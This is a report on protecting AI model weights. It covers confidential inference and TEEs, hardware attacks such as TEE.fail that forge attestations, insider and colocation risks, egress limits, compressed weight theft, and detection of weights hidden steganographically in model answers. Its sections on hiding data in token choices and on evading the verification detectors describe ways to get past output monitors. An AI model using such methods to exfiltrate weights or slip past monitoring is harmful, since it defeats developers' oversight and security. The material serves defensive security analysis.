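Fast patching conflicts with caution about new packages. A company that waited a day before installing any update would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, but it would have left its PHP servers vulnerable for an extra day. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has checked that they come from the project's developers. The owner of an exposed gateway can also take it offline until the fix is installed, if the business can do without it for a few hours.

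## Confidential inference and the TEE.fail attack

Someone who takes over a server can usually read whatever data it is processing, and so can the company that runs it. Fireworks promised not to keep Notion's data, but Notion had no easy way to check. Confidential computing tries to replace such promises with hardware that processes data in isolated memory, which even the server's operator cannot read. Confidential inference is the use of this technique to run AI models. In 2025, researchers defeated this protection with less than $1,000 of equipment, but they had to open the server.

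### Why a model has to be decrypted to run

Encryption works well for stored files and network messages because they can stay encrypted until someone needs to read them. Inference is harder to protect because the accelerator needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply the user's data by the weights. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by allowing calculations on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for the size and speed of today's models. The weights, the prompt and the answer therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere in the data centre. On an ordinary server, the kernel can read the memory of every program, and the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine.

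A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor. The processor decrypts data inside the TEE, works on it there, and encrypts it again before writing it to main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The TEE also disables the debugging functions that normally let engineers watch a running program, and it can produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. Among server TEEs, Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each isolate a whole virtual machine.

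### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Anthropic designed its system with Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, and published it in June 2025. It involves three parties: the model's owner, the user, and the provider whose computers run the model. Each wants to keep its secrets without having to trust the other two. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage. It works as follows:

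1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. The decryption key stays in a key service, which releases keys only under set rules.
2. A program on the provider's server starts the TEE, which can communicate with the outside world only through one narrow channel.
3. The hardware measures the software as it starts, which means calculating checksums of the operating system and the program.
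4. The TEE creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
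6. The TEE decrypts the weights and loads the model.
7. The user's software checks the attestation too, then encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The answer comes back encrypted.

The program inside the TEE is not secret. It is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, and it must not contain passwords or keys, because anyone with a copy could extract them. All three parties need to be sure that it uses the weights and prompts only for inference and doesn't, for example, write them to a log.

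Reading the source code is not enough to establish this, because whoever builds the program could add something to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who builds the program from the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then build its own copy and compare it with the published one.

The key service also needs an up-to-date list of approved software. If an old version with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, receive the key, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

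### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

A company can protect the weights without protecting the prompts. In that case, the provider decrypts each request before passing it to the TEE, so the provider can read the conversation but not the weights. To protect the prompts as well, each request has to stay encrypted from the user to the TEE.

The AI gateway can't filter out dangerous requests if it can't read them, so the filters would have to move inside the TEE with the model. That is possible, but every program added to the TEE adds code that could contain a flaw.

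A customer such as Notion could use attestation to confirm, before sending any data, that the provider's software has no function for storing chats. This works only if the customer, or someone the customer trusts, can inspect the source code. Otherwise the attestation proves only that the server is running the program the model's owner chose, and the customer still has to trust that the owner didn't build in a way to keep the data.

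The owner's main worry is the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the easiest option, but the provider could use it to decrypt the weights. An attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account could also decrypt them. The attacker would only need to find the encrypted weights in storage and change the rule about who may decrypt them, without attacking the TEE. Owners who run their own key service avoid this risk but have to build and defend the service themselves.

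The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5. This is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key whenever the machine restarted. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Even a perfect version of this design protects only the copy of the weights in use, not a forgotten unencrypted backup. A thief can also copy the encrypted weights and keep them in case the key leaks or someone later breaks the encryption. A TEE doesn't protect availability either, because the provider can still switch the server off.

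All three parties also have to trust the chip maker. It designs the isolation and certifies the keys that sign attestations, so a mistake or a dishonest employee there could undermine every TEE built on its chips.

### What Nvidia's accelerators protect

A TEE in the main processor is not enough for a large model, because the computation runs on the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the GPU. The weights and prompts travel there encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them in its own memory, which other software on the server can't read. The GPU also disables its debugging functions and produces its own attestation.

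Nvidia also promotes this as a way for developers to put secret models on their customers' premises. In a plan it has published, the developer delivers the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key after checking the customer's hardware and software. A bank, for example, could then run a leading model in its own server room without seeing the weights or revealing its data to the developer.

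The GPU cannot provide all this protection alone. The program that prepares the data runs on the main processor and has to handle the data in readable form before encrypting it again for the GPU. The H100 therefore depends on a TEE in an Intel or AMD processor, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, points out. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, still relies on the main processor's TEE to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code. They want future accelerators to do both themselves.

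Outsiders have found the details hard to check. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers had to work out parts of the system that Nvidia's official documents barely mention.

#### Rack-wide encryption in Rubin

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so many GPUs share the work and exchange intermediate results. Someone who tapped an unencrypted link between GPUs could read these results. Nvidia's Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the traffic between all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. VentureBeat calls it the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack.

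This makes it practical to run a very large model entirely inside the protected area. The rack also uses Nvidia's own Vera processors, which removes the dependence on Intel and AMD. But encrypting every link does not guarantee security, since TEE.fail succeeded against an encrypted link. How well Rubin resists such attacks depends on how it encrypts its memory, and independent researchers will have to test that.

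#### The cost in speed

Confidential inference slows a model down mainly when data crosses between the main processor and the GPU, because each side must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The performance loss was below 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. At a 7% loss, a provider needs about 108 GPUs to do the work of 100.

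The loss is small because little data moves to or from the GPU during a conversation. A 2,000-word prompt takes up about 12 kilobytes, while a model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 60 GB. The weights move once, when the model loads, and then stay in the GPU's memory. A service that keeps switching between models has to move weights again at each switch. In earlier tests reviewed in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), with the protection on, switching models took longer and the GPU completed less work when it processed requests in batches.

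Speed is therefore a weak reason for a provider of large models to avoid confidential inference, and complexity may be a better one. In a survey cited by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production, but 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestations. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, helped produce the survey, so the real share of organisations using it may be lower.

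### How TEE.fail works

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the interposer they built, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It let them record the encrypted data travelling between the processor and DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, which is within the budget RAND gives an amateur. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, but a TEE is supposed to protect its secrets even from someone who has that control.

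The interposer can detect repeated values, even though it can't decrypt them, because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, as long as the key stays the same. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer sees two encrypted strings and can tell when each one recurs. If they learn what the program stored on one occasion, they can recognise that answer from then on.

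The TEE.fail team used repetitions in encrypted values to recover a secret key from Intel's attestation system. When the system signs a report, it looks up values in a table in an order that depends on the key. By matching the encrypted values, the researchers could reconstruct the key from a single signature.

Intel chose deterministic encryption so that TEEs could protect far more memory. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and would have resisted this kind of attack, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). But it could protect only 512 MB, less than 1% of the 60 GB model in the example above, while the server version can protect 1 TB. The extra memory made confidential inference practical for large models, but it came with weaker encryption.

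### What a false attestation allows

Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen key to sign attestations for software that was not running in a TEE. One of their forged attestations passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

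In the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design, an attacker with a forged attestation could pass the check in step 5 by passing off an unprotected machine as one running the approved software in a TEE. A key service that accepted the attestation would send the attacker the key to the weights, and users who relied on the same check would send their prompts to the attacker's machine.

The researchers came close to demonstrating this with Nvidia's system. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, and chatbot software running without any TEE protection then passed Nvidia's check. They did this without breaking into the GPU or reading its memory, because the forged Intel report gave them control of the part of the system that the GPU depends on.

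An attacker without access to the developer's data centre can buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract the processor's key at home, and use it to forge attestations for other machines. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, guarding the developer's own servers won't stop this attack.

The team also attacked AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it can't stop a device attached to the memory from reading the signals. The researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

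### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap, from the same American universities, had used the method a month earlier on older servers with DDR4 memory. It also cost under $1,000 in second-hand electronics and extracted an attestation key from SGX (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). According to the Ritual engineer's essay, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

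Unlike WireTap, which was published at the same time, Battering RAM changes the signals between processor and memory. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. The device costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed it with the University of Birmingham.

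| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of the device | Memory type | What the device does | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
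| DDRop | September 2026 | "Low-cost" | DDR5 | Discards new data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

### How Intel and AMD replied

Neither company disputed the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but repeats that such physical attacks are outside the protection Intel promises for its TEEs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no countermeasures.

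A software update could not fix the problem because the encryption is built into the processor, and Intel told the TEE.fail team that it could not change this part of existing chips. In a notice about the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) pointed to an optional mode on some newer processors that checks whether memory has been altered. This helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect addresses, but not against a device that only reads memory traffic.

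The makers had stated these limits years before. Intel's notice cites a document from 2021, and AMD's cites its original technical paper on SEV-SNP. But many buyers thought confidential computing meant they no longer had to trust whoever ran the server. Some blockchain projects even accepted machines from anyone with a valid attestation, wherever the machines stood. Intel now advises customers to check a site's physical security before relying on its TEEs.

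### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that drops new data on its way to memory. The processor later reads the old data still stored there and decrypts it successfully, without detecting that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and to forge attestations. Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the server (The Hacker News, 2026: *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*).

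DDRop makes a physical attack easier to hide. Earlier devices for DDR5 were bulky and forced the memory to run more slowly, which an alert operator might have noticed. The new device is small, works at full speed, and takes minutes to install.

Two other attacks from 2026 don't need an interposer, so locks would not stop them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The chip derives its attestation key from that secret, so an attacker who extracts it could forge attestations even if the processor is in a well-guarded building.

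The other flaw concerns the connection between the user and the TEE. A user's software can check a genuine server's attestation and still encrypt its data for a different, compromised machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately was among those affected. The underlying problem is similar to TEE.fail's, because an attestation identifies the software a machine is running but not where the machine is or who controls it.

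### What locks, guards and staff have to cover

A developer who uses confidential inference to protect against a capable thief still needs to control who can open the servers. The large cloud companies are good at this. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. Such a site offers far more protection than memory encryption against an outsider with $1,000 of equipment.

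Insiders are harder to stop. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could install an interposer and that the attack would leave no trace. In the essay, the engineer argues that the attack would be hard to keep secret, because somebody has to bring in the device, fit it to a working server and collect the data. Both can be right, because the server's own logs may show nothing unusual even if a camera or a colleague catches the person doing it.

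Having technicians work in pairs greatly reduces the risk of an insider attack. Suppose 40 technicians at a site can open the servers, and each has a 1% chance per year of accepting a bribe, independently of the others. If one corrupt technician is enough, the site has about a 33% chance of an attack each year. If they work in 20 fixed pairs and both members have to be corrupt, the chance falls to 0.2%. The real benefit would be smaller, because colleagues can recruit each other and people stop watching closely after years of routine work.

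The owner also has a chance to catch an intruder who fits an interposer, because this means removing a memory module, which requires switching off an ordinary server. The restarted server must then request the key to the weights again. The owner can set the key service to withhold the key after any unplanned restart until two people have inspected the machine. This would delay recovery from ordinary crashes, so it suits a small number of servers with very valuable weights better than a large public service.

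#### Checking where a machine is

Data-centre guards can't stop an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a server at home, so the key service also has to check which processor an attestation comes from. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. The service would then reject a forged attestation based on any other processor. The listed servers still need physical protection, because an attacker who reaches one can extract a key that the service accepts.

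Cloud customers often can't make such a list, because they don't know which machine they will get. They need the provider to vouch for the machine's location, and the large providers differ in whether and how they do this. According to the Ritual engineer, attestations from Google's ordinary TDX virtual machines did not show that the machine belonged to Google. He said he could have produced an attestation that looked the same by running Google's published start-up software in his basement. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in its cloud, but it also adds a layer of Microsoft software that customers can't fully check. With Amazon's Nitro system, AWS itself signs the attestation, so the customer openly relies on AWS.

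Intel has published a standard way for the owner of a building to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for this were not yet available when the essay appeared. Such a signature would let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines too. But customers would still have to trust the operator's word, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Models on a customer's premises

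Nvidia's plan for running secret models in customers' own server rooms is the hardest case. The developer wants to hide the weights from the customer, but the customer owns the servers, employs the technicians and controls the cameras. A dishonest customer could spend weeks on a physical attack uninterrupted. Developers who send their most valuable models to such sites rely on contracts and the customer's reputation at least as much as on encryption.

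The risk is more acceptable for an older model that would do little harm if it leaked. In this arrangement, the customer's data is also safer than the weights, because the customer controls the building and has no reason to attack its own machines.

### American and Chinese companies in one building

Companies in a colocation centre own their equipment but share the building, power, cooling and often maintenance staff. Shah and Feldman warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that an American company could be training a leading model inches away from a Chinese tenant that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing heavily in Southeast Asia, where American companies are also looking for space. Data-centre owners rarely reveal who their other tenants are.

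An attack like TEE.fail requires someone to open the right server and fit a device inside it. A neighbouring Chinese tenant whose staff can enter only their own locked area is therefore little better placed to carry it out than any other outsider. Contractors are a greater danger. Shah and Feldman point out that local, short-term contractors often replace servers during routine maintenance. A contractor who works for several tenants may have a good reason to open the American company's machines, and spending 15 minutes with a server would not look unusual.

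Confidential computing still reduces what a dishonest contractor can do. Someone who removes a disk gets only encrypted weights, and someone who plugs a laptop into the server can't read the TEE's memory without special equipment and the knowledge to use it. That requirement stops most casual thieves but not an intelligence service. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent another tenant from stopping the servers by attacking the shared cooling system.

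Shah and Feldman give no example of an AI developer losing weights to a neighbour. They criticise the abandonment of rules, some of which were drafted by the US Commerce Department, where Shah used to work. One of the department's rules, from January 2025, would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. This would have protected weights against attacks such as GPUHammer, but not against a technician with access to both sets of machines.

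The threat to the largest models is also smaller than the article suggests. By the article's figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so the average colocation site must be fairly small. The giant sites where companies train their leading models usually have one main tenant. Colocation matters more for inference, because a company that wants to answer users in Singapore quickly needs a copy of its weights nearby and may have to rent whatever space it can find.

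A company in that position can rent a separate room with its own locks and cameras, and have its employees accompany every contractor. It can also insist on learning who the other tenants are, but these markets have almost no vacant space, so the landlord may choose a less demanding customer. If the company can't get these terms, it would be safer to keep its most valuable weights out of the building and serve local users with a less capable model, or from a better-guarded site further away. A site 2,000 km away adds about 20 milliseconds, which a chatbot user would hardly notice.

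## Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, a measure called an egress limit. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit can stretch a theft from minutes to months, even if the thief has already got past the locks, guards and software barriers.

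### The May 2025 protections

Anthropic introduced the limits with Claude Opus 4, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

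Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a programme of more than 100 new security controls. Most follow established practice at other companies. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

Anthropic's egress limits restrict how fast data can leave the secure computing environments where the weights are kept. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and did not publish the permitted rate. It expected to lower the rate over time until even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made attacks easier to detect.

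The ASL-3 protections cover attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. They do not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. They also exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3 does include them.

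Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm. That may be true of weapons, but a state could also want the weights for their commercial value or to speed up its own AI research.

### What Anthropic has changed since

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and repeated that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report kept the limits on the list. Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. Anthropic also expected thieves to become more interested in the weights as it closed off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

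Later that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. This complements a rate limit on how much data can pass through permitted connections. Anthropic had also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that contain weights.

In 2025 Anthropic suggested that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. By May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, after building prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, Anthropic said it planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. The model's answers still have to leave such an environment, so it needs an egress limit too.

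### How long a theft takes

The basic calculation is a single division:

**time to steal = size of the weights ÷ rate of undetected outflow**

An unrestricted link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 GB a second. If a model's weights occupy 1 terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, an attacker could steal them over that link in 80 seconds, before anyone could respond.

Suppose data can leave only through a text service that sends its users a total of 4 megabytes (MB) a second, or about a million tokens at four bytes each. An attacker who hijacks the whole service and sends pieces of the weights instead of answers would need about 2.9 days to steal them all, but users would receive gibberish and complain long before that. A more careful attacker could hide the data inside answers that still read normally. If hidden data makes up 1% of the traffic, the outflow is 40 kilobytes (kB) a second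 and the theft takes about 289 days, by which time the developer may have a much better model.

The thief also has to receive the answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that the thief does this through fake customer accounts, and that an average user generates about ten pages of text a day. At roughly 30 kB for ten pages, 1% of the example service's output equals the output of about 115,000 such users. A thief would therefore prefer a few business accounts that generate huge amounts of text, and the provider can watch those accounts more closely.

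### How compression helps the thief

Compressing the weights divides all these times by the same factor. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need a version that works well immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later.

Brown and colleagues built a compression method for this purpose. It splits the weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups. It replaces each real group with the index of the closest typical one, then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. The thief later trains the decompressed model on a modest amount of text to recover abilities lost in compression.

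They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced each weight to an average of 1.15 bits, then repaired the model by training it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A model with random weights that received the same repair training did no better than guessing, so the compressed weights preserved the knowledge.

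| Exit available to the thief | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free 100 Gbit/s link | 80 seconds | 5 seconds | Under 1 second |
| All of a 4 MB/s text service | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1% of that service | 289 days | 18 days | 2.9 days |

Brown and colleagues describe their result as 16-fold compression, but going from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, which would lengthen the 18 days to 21. The 100-fold column is much more speculative because it is based on how closely the weights of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, matched the originals after heavy compression, rather than on a test of what the repaired model could do.

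The saving is also smaller if the developer has already compressed the model. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15 makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller, so a 1 TB file would still take 83 days through the 1% exit.

Even so, a shorter theft gives the defender much less time to notice. If the security team has a 1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day, a 289-day theft has about a 5% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 83% for an 18-day theft. An egress limit based on the uncompressed size of the weights could therefore be far too high.

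### Why a hardware limit doesn't depend on detection

Monitoring fails if the attacker's traffic looks normal, and an attacker who gains control of a router may be able to raise a limit set in software. A hardware limit, such as a link that physically cannot carry more than a fixed number of bits per second, avoids both problems. It restricts all traffic equally, so it works even if nobody recognises the theft.

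In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat a physical limit as the main protection against removing weights over the network, with monitoring as an addition. The standard requires other controls where the weights aren't much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

This condition is hard for a public service to meet. For the theft of 1 TB to take at least a year, outgoing data can't exceed about 32 kB, or 8,000 tokens, a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that limit allows the service to handle about 160 people at once. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the limit has to fall to 2 kB a second, which is enough for ten people.

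A research team that uses a secret model internally could work within such a limit more easily. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less data, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining many experimental results into a summary. Programs that need large amounts of data can run in the same isolated area as the weights (a "weight enclave" in the draft) so the data never crosses the boundary.

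Anthropic describes its limits only as network-level restrictions, not as the physical limit that RAND's SL4 requires. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker who controls the network equipment could change them.

### Busy sites and other exits

A busy inference site needs enough outgoing bandwidth for its peak traffic. Text needs the least. Ten thousand simultaneous voice conversations at 3 kB a second each need 30 MB a second, and an attacker who hijacked all of that bandwidth could take the 1 TB model in about nine hours. Images and video need even more.

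Limits on separate machines also add up. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who breaks into 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Likewise, if ten sites each have a limit that makes a theft take 289 days, an attacker inside all ten needs only 29. The developer therefore has to set the limit for all copies of the weights together.

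#### Moving checkpoints

Developers sometimes have to move weights between sites. Sending a 1 TB checkpoint within an hour requires 278 MB a second, almost 7,000 times the 40 kB a second in the example. The developer can build a separate encrypted link that reaches only the other site and opens only when two people approve a transfer. But each exception gives an attacker another route to try. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls.

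In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues instead propose that staff carry large transfers on encrypted disks. This works for an occasional checkpoint but hardly for a training run that spans several sites. They concede that such training may become infeasible and suggest, as a speculative alternative, that some kinds of training could exchange updates by disk once a day.

#### Management networks

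The limit also has to cover the separate network for the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which usually bypasses the main exit. An attacker who got the weights onto a 1-gigabit-per-second management link could send 1 TB in just over two hours. Links for logs, backups and remote maintenance raise the same problem. Blocking all outgoing traffic by default helps find forgotten exits, because whatever depends on them stops working.

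#### Carrying out a disk

A drive smaller than a chocolate bar can hold 1 TB, and copying the weights to it at 1 GB a second takes about 17 minutes. Network limits have no effect on this kind of theft, and Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude it from their calculations. The defences are encrypted storage, disabled ports, searches at the exit, and technicians who work in pairs. Searches become harder if staff regularly carry disks between sites for legitimate transfers, so guards need a record of which disks may leave.

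A limit on outgoing data also can't stop a customer from using a model's ordinary answers to train another model with some of the same abilities, since no weights leave the building.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

If a public service can't lower its limit far enough, it can try to reduce the share of its traffic that a thief can use. A thief could hide stolen data inside harmless-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Language models offer many opportunities for this because several words are often plausible at the same point in a sentence. An attacker who controls the server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice who receives the answer could read off the bits.

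Rinberg and colleagues, including Keri Warr of Anthropic, designed a check for such choices. A model normally picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the server should pick almost exactly the same tokens again.

The check has three steps:

1. A separate machine logs each prompt, answer and seed.
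2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample and uses a trusted copy of the model to work out which token the seed should have produced at each position. It reads the prompt and the finished answer in one pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer again.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from the expected ones.

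Honest servers also produce some mismatches. Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, rounding could affect about 2% of tokens. The verification server therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each mismatch. If rounding is an unlikely cause, the server labels the token "suspicious", or "dangerous" if the token is also outside the model's top few choices.

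Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. In the 4 MB/s example, the theft would take about 580 days instead of 2.9, or 36 days with 16-fold compression.

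The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of results. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the method suggests, and errors are independent, a 1% rate would cause at least one false alarm in 99% of honest 500-token answers, compared with about 5% of them at a 0.01% rate.

Checking a small sample of answers is enough if the attacker hides data in many of them. A service that sends 1 TB a day in answers of 2 kB sends 500 million answers. If 1% contain hidden data, rechecking one answer in 5,000 would cover about 1,000 of those each day. But the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and the logs and the verification server have to be secure. The method doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as small variations in the delay between tokens.

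### Fewer false alarms, and an attacker who knows the seed

In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address the false alarms by combining weak evidence from many answers instead of judging each token separately. Their detector keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after answers with mismatches that rounding seldom causes, and falls after answers without them. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, but only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to calibrate it.

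When the attacker didn't know the seed, the detector caught the attack in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can limit their changes to near-ties, where rounding could plausibly explain a different token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector missed this attacker in every run of 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

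In the same tests, the 2025 method raised an alarm in nearly every honest run and never caught the attacker who didn't know the seed. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had set it to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, because Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm rule to each operator. The result shows that the rule for combining evidence is essential, but it doesn't refute the calculated limit on hidden data.

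At 0.03 bits per token, the example service would leak the 1 TB model in a little over eight years, or in about six months with 16-fold compression. A real service could also check far more than 250 answers in that time, which might expose the attacker. But a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from storage needs only that key to decrypt them, so the inference server must have as little access to keys as possible.

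By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. Its stated purpose is to ensure that nobody has tampered with the model's output. While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless error. The check could also help find hidden weight data, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate or said it uses the prototype for this.

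## Copying Claude through its public interface

An egress limit slows someone stealing weights, but it has to let ordinary answers through to customers. A competitor can use those answers for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that it takes on the teacher's abilities. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude, which doesn't require breaking into a data centre that holds the weights.

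In the simplest form of distillation, the student's developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes to the same question, and training then makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude covertly and on an industrial scale. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so those companies could not open ordinary accounts.

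### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

In February, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, targeting coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's 150,000 were mostly about reasoning. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers and to reword politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

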